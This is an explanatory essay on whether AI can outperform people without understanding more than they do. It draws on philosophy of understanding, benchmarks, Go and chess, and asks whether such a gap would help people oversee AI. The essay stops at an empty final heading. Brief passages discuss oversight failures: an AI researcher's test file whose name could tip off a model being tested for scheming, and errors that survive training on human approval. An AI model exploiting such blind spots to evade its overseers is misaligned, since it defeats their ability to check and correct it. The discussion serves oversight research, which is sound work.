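# Can AI outperform people without understanding more than they do, and would that help people oversee it?

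## The claim and its parts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform people at a growing number of tasks. Chess programs overtook the best grandmasters around the turn of the century. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture in geometry that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed eighty years earlier. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts the episode at length. Whether such systems also understand more than people do is a separate question. On the ordinary view, to understand something is to grasp how its parts fit together and why, well enough to explain it, predict it and adapt when circumstances change, though philosophers disagree about what that takes. Some researchers hold that AI can outperform people without understanding more than they do, a supposed state called an *understanding gap*.

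The idea bears on a practical problem. People are supposed to oversee AI, which means checking its work and conduct with the power to correct or stop it, and it is not obvious how the weaker performer can check the stronger one. An understanding gap would offer a way out. The argument runs:

1. AI can surpass people in performance across many tasks.
2. This does not require it to understand more than they do.
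3. Whoever understands more can catch errors that the other misses.
4. So people keep an oversight edge: they can catch errors or misconduct that the AI, or another AI like it, would not catch.

Nobody appears to have defended all four steps together in print, though different people have defended separate steps. The philosopher Daniel Dennett believed in the gap between performance and understanding but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) described machines as getting impressive results by mining data for patterns, without comprehending what they were doing. He thought the danger was that people would over-credit such machines and let their own skills waste away, resulting in "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

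The argument has two weaknesses even before we consider the evidence. First, step 2 is only the claim that AI *need not* understand more than people. That would be true of an AI that understood as much as its overseers, or even more, but step 4 requires that people actually understand more. The second weakness is in the move from step 2 to step 3. Catching errors is itself a task on which people and machines can be scored. If AI can beat people at chess without understanding more, it might also beat them at catching errors. A defender of the argument has to explain why catching errors depends on understanding when so many other tasks apparently do not.

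### How developers train and test a language model

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, explains their training in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple simulated neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength called weights. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion weights. At each step of training, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the words "deserved" and "expected" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then works out which weights to change, and by how much, to make the actual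 next word more probable.

That produces a system that continues text. Turning it into one that answers questions or writes programs takes more training, much of it by reinforcement learning. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to learn a strategy that maximises a long-term reward, such as winning a game. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The technology magazine Stuff (2026) summarises the process as a loop of acting, observing and adjusting. For a language model, the reward may come from human workers who choose the best of several responses, or from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code.

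One kind of training rewards the right word and the other rewards the right outcome, so neither scores understanding directly. This is the simplest reason to believe step 2, but it is far from decisive, because understanding may be the best way to get the right word. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately is learning a world model, an internal representation of how things work from which it can derive new predictions. Learning from human text also doesn't limit a model to human-level performance. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, argues that a model's weights can hold people's tacit knowledge in a form that engineers can use in ways those people cannot.

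Developers measure the result with benchmarks, which are collections of test items meant to gauge a particular ability. GSM8K consists of more than eight thousand primary-school word problems. The usual score is the share of items the system gets right. University of Sydney (2026) commentators point out that a student who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because for people the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. That inference is less reliable for a machine that may have been trained on the questions. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell cites a network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, partly because it relied on the presence of a ruler, which was more common in pictures of malignant lesions.

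Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP retrieves stored measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time, and gets 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. LOOK-UP scores higher, but it has no answer for a time missing from its table, whereas EQUATION can still calculate one. So a higher score does not guarantee deeper understanding. But LOOK-UP does only one narrow task, and the example leaves open whether a system with broad competence, meaning good performance across many different kinds of task, could also outperform another without understanding more.

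### Superhuman compared with whom?

"Superhuman" is an incomplete description without a task and a comparison group. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, reserves the word for systems far better than the top humans. Companies often use it in announcements for systems that meet a much lower standard.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much the comparison group matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and paid online raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot were accurate.

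| Who judged the sentences | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several raters | 80.6% |
| The AI alone | 87.7% |
| The AI, with raters taking the cases where its confidence was low | 89.3% |

The AI was superhuman in the sense that it outperformed the average rater. It also outperformed a small committee, but did worse than people and AI working together. The raters had no special training in checking facts, so the results don't show how the AI would compare with the best expert.

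Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the last comparison in that table is the one that matters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that people with AI assistance are no less intelligent, in any useful sense of the word, than the AI alone. They concede that chess is an exception, because a person paired with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. This concession is larger than it may look, because in any field that becomes like chess in this respect, people with AI assistance do no better than the AI alone.

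The choice of task matters just as much. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, takes its examples as proof that AI can surpass people on constrained problems with well-specified goals. On other problems, it is hard even to measure whether AI has surpassed people. Manheim observes that grandmasters could once have graded a chess program's moves, but by the late 1990s the moves they preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Chess engines can be tested by playing one another, but medicine has no equivalent. If an AI spots a cancer that no radiologist can see on the scan, a test whose answers come from radiologists will count that as a mistake. Step 1 is therefore well supported where a game, a proof or some later event settles who was right, and much less so where the answer key comes from human opinion.

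### Two readings of "exceeding human understanding"

People who say that AI will exceed human understanding may mean either that it will understand more than people do or that people will be unable to understand what it produces.

People may be unable to follow an AI's work even when the AI understands no more than they do, and an AI can also outperform people with work they can follow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very accurate, but The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* criticizes it for offering no explanatory model that a person could take in. Few people would conclude that AlphaFold understands biology better than biologists. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture succeeded where eighty years of human effort had failed, but on the day it was announced, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument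 and put it into ordinary mathematical language. Safety researchers worry most about AI that both surpasses people and produces work they can't follow. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider future AI systems that research whether their own successors are safe, and warn that people may be unable to follow the resulting arguments.

| | People can follow what it produces | People cannot follow what it produces |
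|---|---|---|
| **The AI understands no more than people** | A look-up table of falling distances | AlphaFold's predictions, which arrive without an explanation |
| **The AI understands more than people** | The disproof of Erdős's conjecture, if finding it took more understanding than people had | A future AI's safety argument, too intricate for any human reviewer |

Which row a system belongs in depends on what counts as understanding. Its column is easier to determine by observation, though a result can change columns as people work on it. For example, the mathematicians had to discuss, simplify and improve the machine's argument before their field could absorb it. AI may also be easier to follow in some domains than in others. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* suggests that the rules of chess keep even superhuman play mostly understandable, and contrasts this with capability that might grow until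 nobody could understand it.

The four-step argument concludes only that an AI need not understand more than people do to outperform them. Much of the worry about oversight is that people may not understand what the AI does. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes a system smarter than its overseer, whose actions might be too complex to understand and whose flaws might be too subtle to catch, though it says people could still directly review the models of its day. An AI with no understanding at all could cause the same difficulty if its output were complicated enough. People can sometimes check an answer without following how the AI reached it. For example, a laboratory can compare a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold with the real protein.

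### What oversight needs

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when they judge that a risk calls for it. By this definition, oversight succeeds when it makes harm rarer or less severe.

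Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist who audits its findings needs the scans and a record of the tool's diagnoses as evidence, time set aside by the hospital for the review, the competence to recognise a missed bleed, and the power to change the diagnosis or get the tool withdrawn. Oversight fails if any one of these is missing. They warn that giving overseers responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

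Understanding is mainly a matter of competence. An overseer who understands the subject better than the AI may still have no time to use that advantage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps. They can work at superhuman speed and scale, and some of their actions may be impossible to undo. Overseers can also lose the power to overrule an AI, and for defensible reasons. Dennett foresaw that once a diagnostic machine had proved more reliable than doctors, any doctor who overruled it would risk a malpractice suit.

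### Four possible answers

*A lasting gap gives people an edge.* This is the conclusion of the four-step argument, and each of its supporters holds part of it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. They were claiming a lasting gap, but did not address oversight. Park supports the part about oversight, saying that trained mathematicians can "detect errors that formal systems miss". Jain and colleagues found that people did better than the AI where its confidence was low, but they explain this by differences in the errors each side makes and do not claim that people understood more. Barak and Edelman also expect people aided by AI to keep control of long-term strategy, because they think the world is too chaotic for superior intellect to gain much from elaborate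 plans.

*There is no gap, because enough competence is understanding.* Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, comes close to this view. R&D World reports him as saying that people understand language in much the same way as large language models. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about general intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They infer it from performance, as people do with one another, using tiers of evidence that rise from conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary discovery. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they held in February 2026 that the leading models had met the first two. Erdős's conjecture was resolved three months later. Sutskever's position is less clear than his remark about world models suggests, because in 2025 he also said that these models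 generalize "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they cope less well with cases unlike those in their training.

*There is a gap, but it doesn't help people oversee AI.* Dennett's fears are in line with this view. Bowkis and colleagues show how it could happen, though most of their argument would hold whatever AI understands. Training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice, and some of those mistakes are unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI doing research might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would tip off the model being tested. Any reviewer could fix that in seconds, but it may not occur to anyone to look. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support for the general worry in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They found that committees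 of people were right where an AI was wrong on 12.7% of items, but the methods they tried for exploiting this captured little of the possible gain.

*People need not understand more than an AI does to oversee it.* Narayanan and Kapoor state this view most clearly. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and strict limits on what each system can reach. These measures would be worth having whichever of the other answers is true. Park would also require AI systems to state their decisive claims in a form a computer can check, so that nobody has to rely on the system's own account of why it is right. Park admits that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer a badly specified question. Noticing these problems takes someone who knows the subject.

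## What understanding is, and whether enough skill amounts to it

Noticing a false premise may take more than knowing many facts about a subject. A student can memorise facts from a textbook and still understand very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* remarks that it is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows hardly anything.

Knowing an isolated fact can take little effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of knowing that it is raining, which a person can learn by opening their eyes, with no idea of why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more effort, and it concerns how things are connected. It also seems harder to pass on. If a friend reports that the litmus paper turned red because it touched acid, the listener knows why it turned red. According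 to the philosopher Bradford Skow, the listener still doesn't understand why, having no idea how acid does this. Others reply that if understanding required knowing the mechanism, people would understand almost nothing in daily life, not even why their eyes water when they chop onions.

Much of that disagreement disappears if understanding comes in degrees. The listener understands a little about the litmus paper and a chemist understands a lot more. Degrees matter for the understanding gap too, because an AI could understand a good deal and still understand less than an expert.

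Some philosophers think that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck can spoil understanding just as it spoils knowledge. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that the abilities said to set understanding apart, such as constructing explanations and drawing conclusions, are the same kind of abilities that ordinary knowledge involves. If they are right, the argument that overseers would have an advantage still holds, but the advantage would be described as knowing how things depend on one another.

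Few philosophers today equate understanding with the feeling of having understood. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how pedals propel a bicycle when they are badly mistaken. Any comparison between people and machines therefore has to test the people as well.

### Accounts that turn on skill

Alison Hills, a philosopher, analyses understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Take the fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the reason for it, which is that the air pressure is lower there. On Hills's account, someone who understands why can:

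1. follow another person's explanation of the fact;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude, when told only about the lower pressure, that the water will boil at a lower temperature;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a related case, for example that water in a pressure cooker boils at a higher temperature because the pressure there is higher;
5. give the right reason when told only the fact;
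6. give the right reason in the related case.

The abilities on Hills's list that involve a related case best distinguish understanding from a good memory. Hills considers all six abilities necessary, but accepts that people have them to different degrees and that the list may need additions.

An examiner can test everything on this list by asking questions. So a system with broad competence, including the ability to explain things and apply explanations to new cases, meets Hills's requirements for understanding. That leaves hardly any room for an understanding gap. There is more room in a narrow system such as a chess engine, which cannot put the reason for a move into its own words or follow anyone else's explanation. On Hills's account, it outplays grandmasters without understanding why its moves are good. But this gap is easy to detect, because anyone can ask the engine for an explanation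 and get none.

Christoph Kelp, another philosopher, objects to ability accounts by imagining a being that knows every truth, including which truths follow from which, but never infers or predicts anything. Kelp thinks such a being would understand everything. A defender of ability accounts can answer that if the being could draw inferences but never did, it would still have the relevant ability, and that if it couldn't, it wouldn't understand, however much it knew.

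Henk de Regt also explains understanding in terms of skill, specifically skill in using a theory. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposed a criterion for when a theory is intelligible to the scientists who use it. They must be able to recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as a swarm of moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, without working out by how much. (Intelligibility here is a relation between a theory and its users, and is unrelated to whether people can follow an AI's output.) According to a review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills, so one group may find a theory intelligible that another does not.

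*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) applies these ideas to machines and proposes judging future "android scientists" by the same criteria as human ones. A simulation that solves the equations for a gas gets the pressure right every time, but nothing in it corresponds to a physicist's quick recognition of what will happen, so it seems to perform without understanding. However, it is unclear what "without performing exact calculations" would mean for a computer, since everything it does is calculation of some kind. The most natural reading is that the system should find the direction of change with far less computation than solving the equations takes. Checking that requires looking at how the system gets its answers, so de Regt's account leaves a little more room than Hills's for a gap between performance and understanding.

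### Accounts that require a certain inner structure

Jonathan Kvanvig distinguishes having pieces of information from grasping how they fit together. In one of his examples, a reader with dyslexia misreads an error-filled history of the Comanche and, by sheer luck, turns every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader can understand the subject, because the resulting information is true and fits together, wherever it came from. Duncan Pritchard and others find that implausible. If Kvanvig is right, mistakes in a language model's training text do not by themselves prevent it from understanding. Its understanding would depend on the information it ends up with and how that information fits together.

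Catherine Elgin also takes the object of understanding to be a "fairly comprehensive, coherent body of information". On accounts like these, right answers are only evidence of understanding, because a system might also produce them from thousands of separately stored answers. A system's skill could therefore exceed its understanding, and how much depends on how well it can perform with disconnected information. These accounts are weakest on what it means to "grasp" a body of information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Kvanvig for never explaining what grasping is, which makes it hard to say what we should look for in a machine.

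Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to make the idea of understanding more definite by describing three levels at which a language model might connect things. At the level of concepts, it registers that "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of an orange suspension bridge refer to the same object. At the level of facts, it links the bridge to other things, such as the city where it stands. At the level of principles, it replaces many memorised facts with one compact rule that generates them. Drawing on research into how networks work internally, they argue that models reach all three levels but also still use cruder shortcuts.

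Michael Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Knowing the explanation is not enough. Someone could learn Newton's laws, and hear from a reliable source that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them, without seeing how. This person would know every statement in the explanation, and that the argument is valid, but would not understand why the planets move as they do.

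Strevens left grasping mostly unanalysed in 2013, but in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) he defines it as an ability to recognise instances. On this account, people grasp what a dog is to the extent that they can accurately tell a wide range of dogs from other things. This is less than Hills requires. According to Strevens, a child who can tell prime numbers from others has a firm grasp of primes, even if the child can do nothing else with them.

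A tester can score recognition, but a high scorer may still have little grasp, as an example from Strevens shows. Biologists often calculate how fast a gene variant will disappear by assuming that animals mate at random. They correct for this false assumption by replacing the real population size with a smaller number, called the effective population. The formula for that number depends on the circumstances. An impatient student memorizes the formulas and the conditions for using each, and gets every straightforward problem right. Yet the student has little grasp of effective population, because infinitely many situations fit none of the formulas and the student has no idea how to derive another. A student can score high with a poor grasp whenever an exam covers only a small part of the range of situations. A system that predicts well but contains no explanation falls even further short of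 understanding, because there is nothing for it to grasp.

In 2013, Strevens also described grasping that a cat is on a mat as being "entirely conscious" of the cat, the mat and how they are placed. If this is taken literally, which he may not have intended, a system without conscious experience could never grasp anything. No improvement in performance could then be enough for AI to understand, if it has no experiences.

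Requiring consciousness for understanding would also be of no use to an overseer. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. A zombie radiologist would, by definition, catch every bleed that a conscious radiologist catches. If consciousness helps people catch errors, a machine without it will miss some, and we can count the misses without settling whether it is conscious. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) accordingly takes no position on consciousness in its account of understanding. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) goes further and sets out a functional definition under which we infer understanding of a task directly from performance on it. Under that definition, a chatbot that passed every possible test would understand everything the tests covered, even if it were a zombie.

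### Whether understanding has to be true

Nobody can know that the earth is flat, because knowledge requires truth. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding does too. Kvanvig takes a middle position, that the central beliefs about a subject must be true but the peripheral ones need not be. On this view, an expert can make a small mistake and still understand the subject, but people with consistent delusions don't understand the events they are deluded about.

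Elgin thinks that even this is too strict. A child who believes that humans descended from apes has some understanding of evolution, although the common ancestor was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Copernicus improved our understanding of the planets with a theory that wrongly had the earth moving in a circle. Scientists also rely on deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas model, for instance, sets the forces between distant molecules to zero. Strevens replies that the model is correct when properly interpreted, because it conveys that those forces make no difference to the behaviour it explains. But he denies that young-earth creationists understand the Grand Canyon, even though they have a detailed story about how a flood carved it in about a year and may feel that they understand it. De Regt (2015), by contrast, in *Scientific understanding*, treats intelligibility rather than truth as the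 crucial condition for understanding.

Performance and understanding might also diverge if a network predicted very well from a false picture of its subject. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets about as well as Copernicus's did. Kvanvig would have to say that such a network did not understand its subject, while Elgin could credit it with some understanding. Both would have reason to test it under new conditions, because a false picture that works in familiar conditions is liable to fail when they change.

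### Three classic cases for a gap

John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

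The most common reply is that the room as a whole, including the man and the rulebook, may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a person may understand English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and left the room, he would be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply answer that his head would then contain two sets of abilities, and that asking him in English about the Chinese set wouldn't reveal whether it includes understanding. Other critics would put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols had some connection with the things they stand for. Searle thought this would only give the man more symbols.

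The dispute continues, but its bearing on oversight is fairly clear. Searle grants that the room performs perfectly. The man inside could never spot a mistake in his rulebook, but a rulebook good enough to match a native speaker would also have to produce the right responses to mistakes, including those in the room's own earlier answers. So if Searle is right, the gap in understanding between people and such a system is permanent, but it gives a human overseer no advantage.

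Ned Block described a lookup-table machine in 1981 to argue against defining intelligence by behaviour. Two people could type only finitely many sensible conversations in an hour. Suppose programmers write them all down. The machine takes the conversation so far, finds it in the table, and types the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. The example also challenges Hills's account, because within the hour the machine could follow and give explanations.

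An obvious objection is that no such machine could exist, since the table would not fit in the universe. Block accepted this, because he needed only a logically possible case to refute a definition. But the objection is important for judging actual machines, because limits on storage help show whether good performance comes from something better than a table. Beckmann and Queloz observe that sceptics tend to picture language models as practical approximations to Block's machine.

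"Competence without comprehension" is Dennett's phrase for a pattern he saw throughout nature. A newly hatched cuckoo gets more food by rolling the other eggs out of the nest, but it has no idea why it does this. Natural selection produced the behaviour without comprehending anything either. Dennett put computers in the same category, since they do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. The usual example in AI is chess. *Do Zombies Understand?* says that chess stood in for understanding in AI research for nearly fifty years. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that people largely abandoned chess as a test of intelligence once engines could "mindlessly" beat the masters by searching through possible continuations.

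The cuckoo, the chess engine and the program that looked up falling distances in a table are each competent at only one thing, so they leave open whether broad competence would amount to understanding. Dennett himself thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built from competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that nature added later. On that view, a machine with enough competences, suitably combined, would comprehend, and he complained that the machines of 2015 fell far short of this.

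### Why a large model cannot be a table

Arithmetic is one way to test how far memory alone could take a system. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ numbers with exactly 20 digits, so there are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of them to multiply. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if each answer took only one bit, the model could store answers for only one pair in every 5 × 10²⁶.

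The product of two 20-digit numbers has 39 or 40 digits, which takes about 130 bits to write down. Even if the model used all its capacity to store separate answers, it could hold only roughly 120 billion of them. The chance that a randomly chosen problem would be among them is about 1.5 in 10²⁹. So a model that reliably multiplies random 20-digit numbers without a calculator or other outside help must be computing the answers by some method much shorter than a table of the answers, rather than looking them up. The same reasoning applies to any skill with far more possible cases than the system has room to store, surely including conversation.

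Some philosophers would regard this as a step towards understanding. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as the compression of information. The method children learn at school compresses multiplication by replacing all 8 × 10³⁹ answers with the hundred products of single digits and rules for shifting and carrying. A pocket calculator also contains a compact, general method, but hardly anyone thinks it understands multiplication. It cannot explain the method or tell when a problem calls for multiplying. So compression may be necessary for understanding a subject this large, but it isn't sufficient.

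A more serious limit of the counting argument is that, although it rules out a table, it does not show that the system has found one general method. The system may have a collection of partial rules, each covering an enormous number of cases. Strevens's biology student is in this position, as is a system that has one rule for the last few digits of a product, another for the first few, and several more for special kinds of number.

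A partial rule can also be very hard to tell from a general one by testing. For example, a program might add numbers of up to 20 digits column by column but lose any carry that has already passed through five columns. For a carry to get that far, one column must add up to ten or more and each of the next five must add up to exactly nine. Two random digits add up to ten or more 45% of the time and to nine 10% of the time, and there are 15 columns where such a run could begin. The program therefore gets about 15 × 0.45 × 0.1⁵ of random problems with 20-digit numbers wrong, or one in 15,000. On a test of a thousand such problems, it would have a better than 90% chance of a perfect score. Yet if asked to add 1 to 999,999, it would lose the carry and answer zero. Long multiplication ends with an addition, so a program that used this adder to multiply would have the same fault.

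Anyone who understands carrying would think to try 999,999 + 1, and would find in seconds a fault that a thousand random tests would probably miss. According to the four-step argument, human overseers would have this kind of advantage. But a second program that routinely tried long runs of nines would find the fault too.

### What a principled gap would have to be

Overseers cannot rely for long on an understanding gap that the next model will close. A gap is *principled* if it follows from how a class of systems learns or stores what it learns, so that more data, more weights and more training of the same kind will not close it. (This differs from Beckmann and Queloz's level of principles, which concerns whether a model has found a rule.) A gap is *temporary* if more of the same would close it. The faulty adder could have either kind. Its gap would be temporary if training on more examples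 eventually taught it to carry across any number of columns. The gap would be principled if each round of training only extended the limit by a column or two, and people could show why training of that kind never yields the general rule.

A principled gap can help overseers only if it also affects what a system does. This excludes Searle's gap and the permanent gap that would follow from requiring consciousness. The useful gap has to be between performance on tasks where AI already beats people and performance on tasks that depend more on seeing how things are connected, such as handling altered problems, defending an explanation under questioning, and noticing that a premise is false. Someone who claims that an AI outperforms people on this second group of tasks too, yet still understands less, may be right in some philosophical sense, but an overseer could not use that difference.

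It would count in favour of a principled gap if, over several generations of models, scores on familiar problems kept rising while the drop in score on altered versions of them stayed about the same and remained larger than the drop for people. It would also count in favour if larger and better-trained networks turned out to contain an ever-growing collection of partial rules and no general ones. It would count against a principled gap if the drop shrank with each generation, if general rules replaced partial ones during training, or if AI systems began to notice false premises that experts had missed.

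A single absurd mistake proves little about whether a model understands. Klowden and Tao mention models that solve hard mathematical problems but also assert that all odd numbers are prime. If later models stop making such mistakes, the mistakes showed at most a temporary gap. Success is not conclusive either. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* warns against treating its own criteria as tests to be passed, because a system might meet them without understanding. It therefore helps to choose the tests in advance. Klowden and Tao think the ability to explain and defend one's work still separates people from machines, but they ask whether we would just change the standard again if machines passed that test.

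Even a long run of failures would not show whether the next model will do better. To call a gap principled, one needs a reason why systems of that kind fail. LeCun and Browning offered such a reason for systems trained on language alone, by describing what they thought that training lacked. Their claim applies to fewer of the leading systems than it once did, because developers now also train models on images and by reinforcement learning.

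## How systems outperform people, and what Go and chess show

Many of the ways in which a machine can outperform people have little to do with seeing how things are connected. A calculator beats a mathematician at long division because it is fast and doesn't slip. The advantages of a language model are less obvious, since it learns so much of what it does by imitating people. Cunningham describes five ways in which an imitator could still do better than the people it imitates:

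1. It can remove noise. People answer the same question differently from one another and from one day to the next, and the typical answer is free of most individual slips.
2. It can cover every specialism. People write mainly about what they know, so a system that predicts what someone would write will answer a question about water like a hydrologist and one about insects like an entomologist.
3. It can combine what different people know, and so answer questions that none of them could answer alone.
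4. It can start from different assumptions about which patterns are likely. A model trained on records of the night sky might predict the position of Venus from a cycle that no astronomer had noticed.
5. It can use tacit knowledge, which people apply without being able to state it. Most people can tell whether a text is persuasive but cannot write one to order. A system that predicts their judgement can try many texts and keep the one they are likely to rate highest.

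### Averages and majorities

Suppose three people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram crate at 80, 110 and 125 kilograms. They are off by 20, 10 and 25 kilograms, but the average of their guesses, 105, is off by only 5. The error of the average is never larger than the average of the errors, though it can be larger than the best guesser's error.

Majority votes work in a similar way. Suppose 25 judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are, and the probability of that is

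∑ C(25, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.85, summing over *k* from 13 to 25,

where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 25. Mediocre judges have become a fairly good committee, although none of them has learned anything.

The gain shrinks if the judges are not independent. If they all copied one source half the time, and that source was right 60% of the time, the majority would be right only about 72% of the time. If the judges were independent but each was right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 15% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that most people share.

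How far this can take a system depends on what "superhuman" means. Cunningham says it could mean making smaller errors than the average person, than the average of everyone's answers, or than the best single person. The most demanding standard is to beat the best person for each question, who may differ from one question to the next. Removing noise and covering every specialism can be enough to meet the easier standards, but to meet the most demanding one, a system has to combine knowledge, start from better assumptions or use tacit knowledge. In 2023 Cunningham could not think of a clear-cut question that a language model could answer and no person could. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture has since provided one, although by then developers no longer trained the leading models by imitation alone.

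A toy version of Cunningham's model shows how combining knowledge works. One shopper has seen a bill of £90 for a lamp, a rug and a clock, and a bill of £70 for the lamp and the clock, and so knows that the rug costs £20. Another has seen the £90 bill and a bill of £50 for the lamp and the rug, and so knows that the clock costs £40. Neither can work out the price of the lamp, but anyone with both shoppers' information can work out that it costs £30 (90 − 20 − 40).

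This is a small piece of reasoning, but a system that did the same across a whole field would find connections that none of its sources had found. So step 2 of the argument, that AI need not understand more than people do, is weaker when a system outperforms people by combining what different people know than when it does so by removing noise or covering every specialism.

Tacit knowledge is a mixed case. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Raters then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The model didn't need to know anything about good summaries that the raters didn't, because their taste was the standard. Cunningham cautions that the human writers may not have been trying to write what the raters wanted.

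### Speed, memory and search

One advantage machines have, whatever they learn from, is memory. Language models train on far more text than any person could read, and can use material that makes up a tiny part of it. Cunningham mentions that GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up about 0.02% of its training text. It could presumably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could.

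Speed matters most when it allows a system to search. The Go program KataGo is a clear example because its search can be switched on and off. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that when KataGo takes its moves straight from its neural network, it is about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe. When it also searches possible continuations, at 4,096 steps per move, it is much stronger than any person. The network and everything it has learned are the same in both cases, so the additional strength comes from using that knowledge thousands of times per move.

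Search can make up for a method that hardly ever works. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 500 independent tries all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so at least one succeeds more than 99% of the time. But this helps only if someone or something can recognise the success, because picking one of the 500 results at random still has only a 1% chance of being right.

The checker also has to be very reliable. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. Among 500 tries, about five will be correct and about five wrong ones will also pass, so an answer that passes is right only about half the time. Games and formal proofs suit this approach because the rules of a game determine who won, and a program can verify each step of a proof. For other tasks, recognising a good answer may be nearly as hard as finding one.

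In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao proposed calling this kind of ability "artificial general cleverness". According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*, he means the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods, which may involve chance, raw computing power or material from the training data. These methods can succeed at many tasks, especially when strict tests filter out wrong results. Tao thinks that cleverness and intelligence go together in people but have become separate in AI. He finds the result useful and impressive, but also "fundamentally unsatisfying and disappointing".

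Tao still drew a similar line between people and machines in his 2026 essay with Klowden, though he did not present it as permanent.

Tao's phrase describes search with a checker well. It is harder to tell which systems it fits, because it concerns how a system finds its answers, and a proof found by improvising and discarding failures can look just like one found through insight.

### Chess models that outplayed the people they learned from

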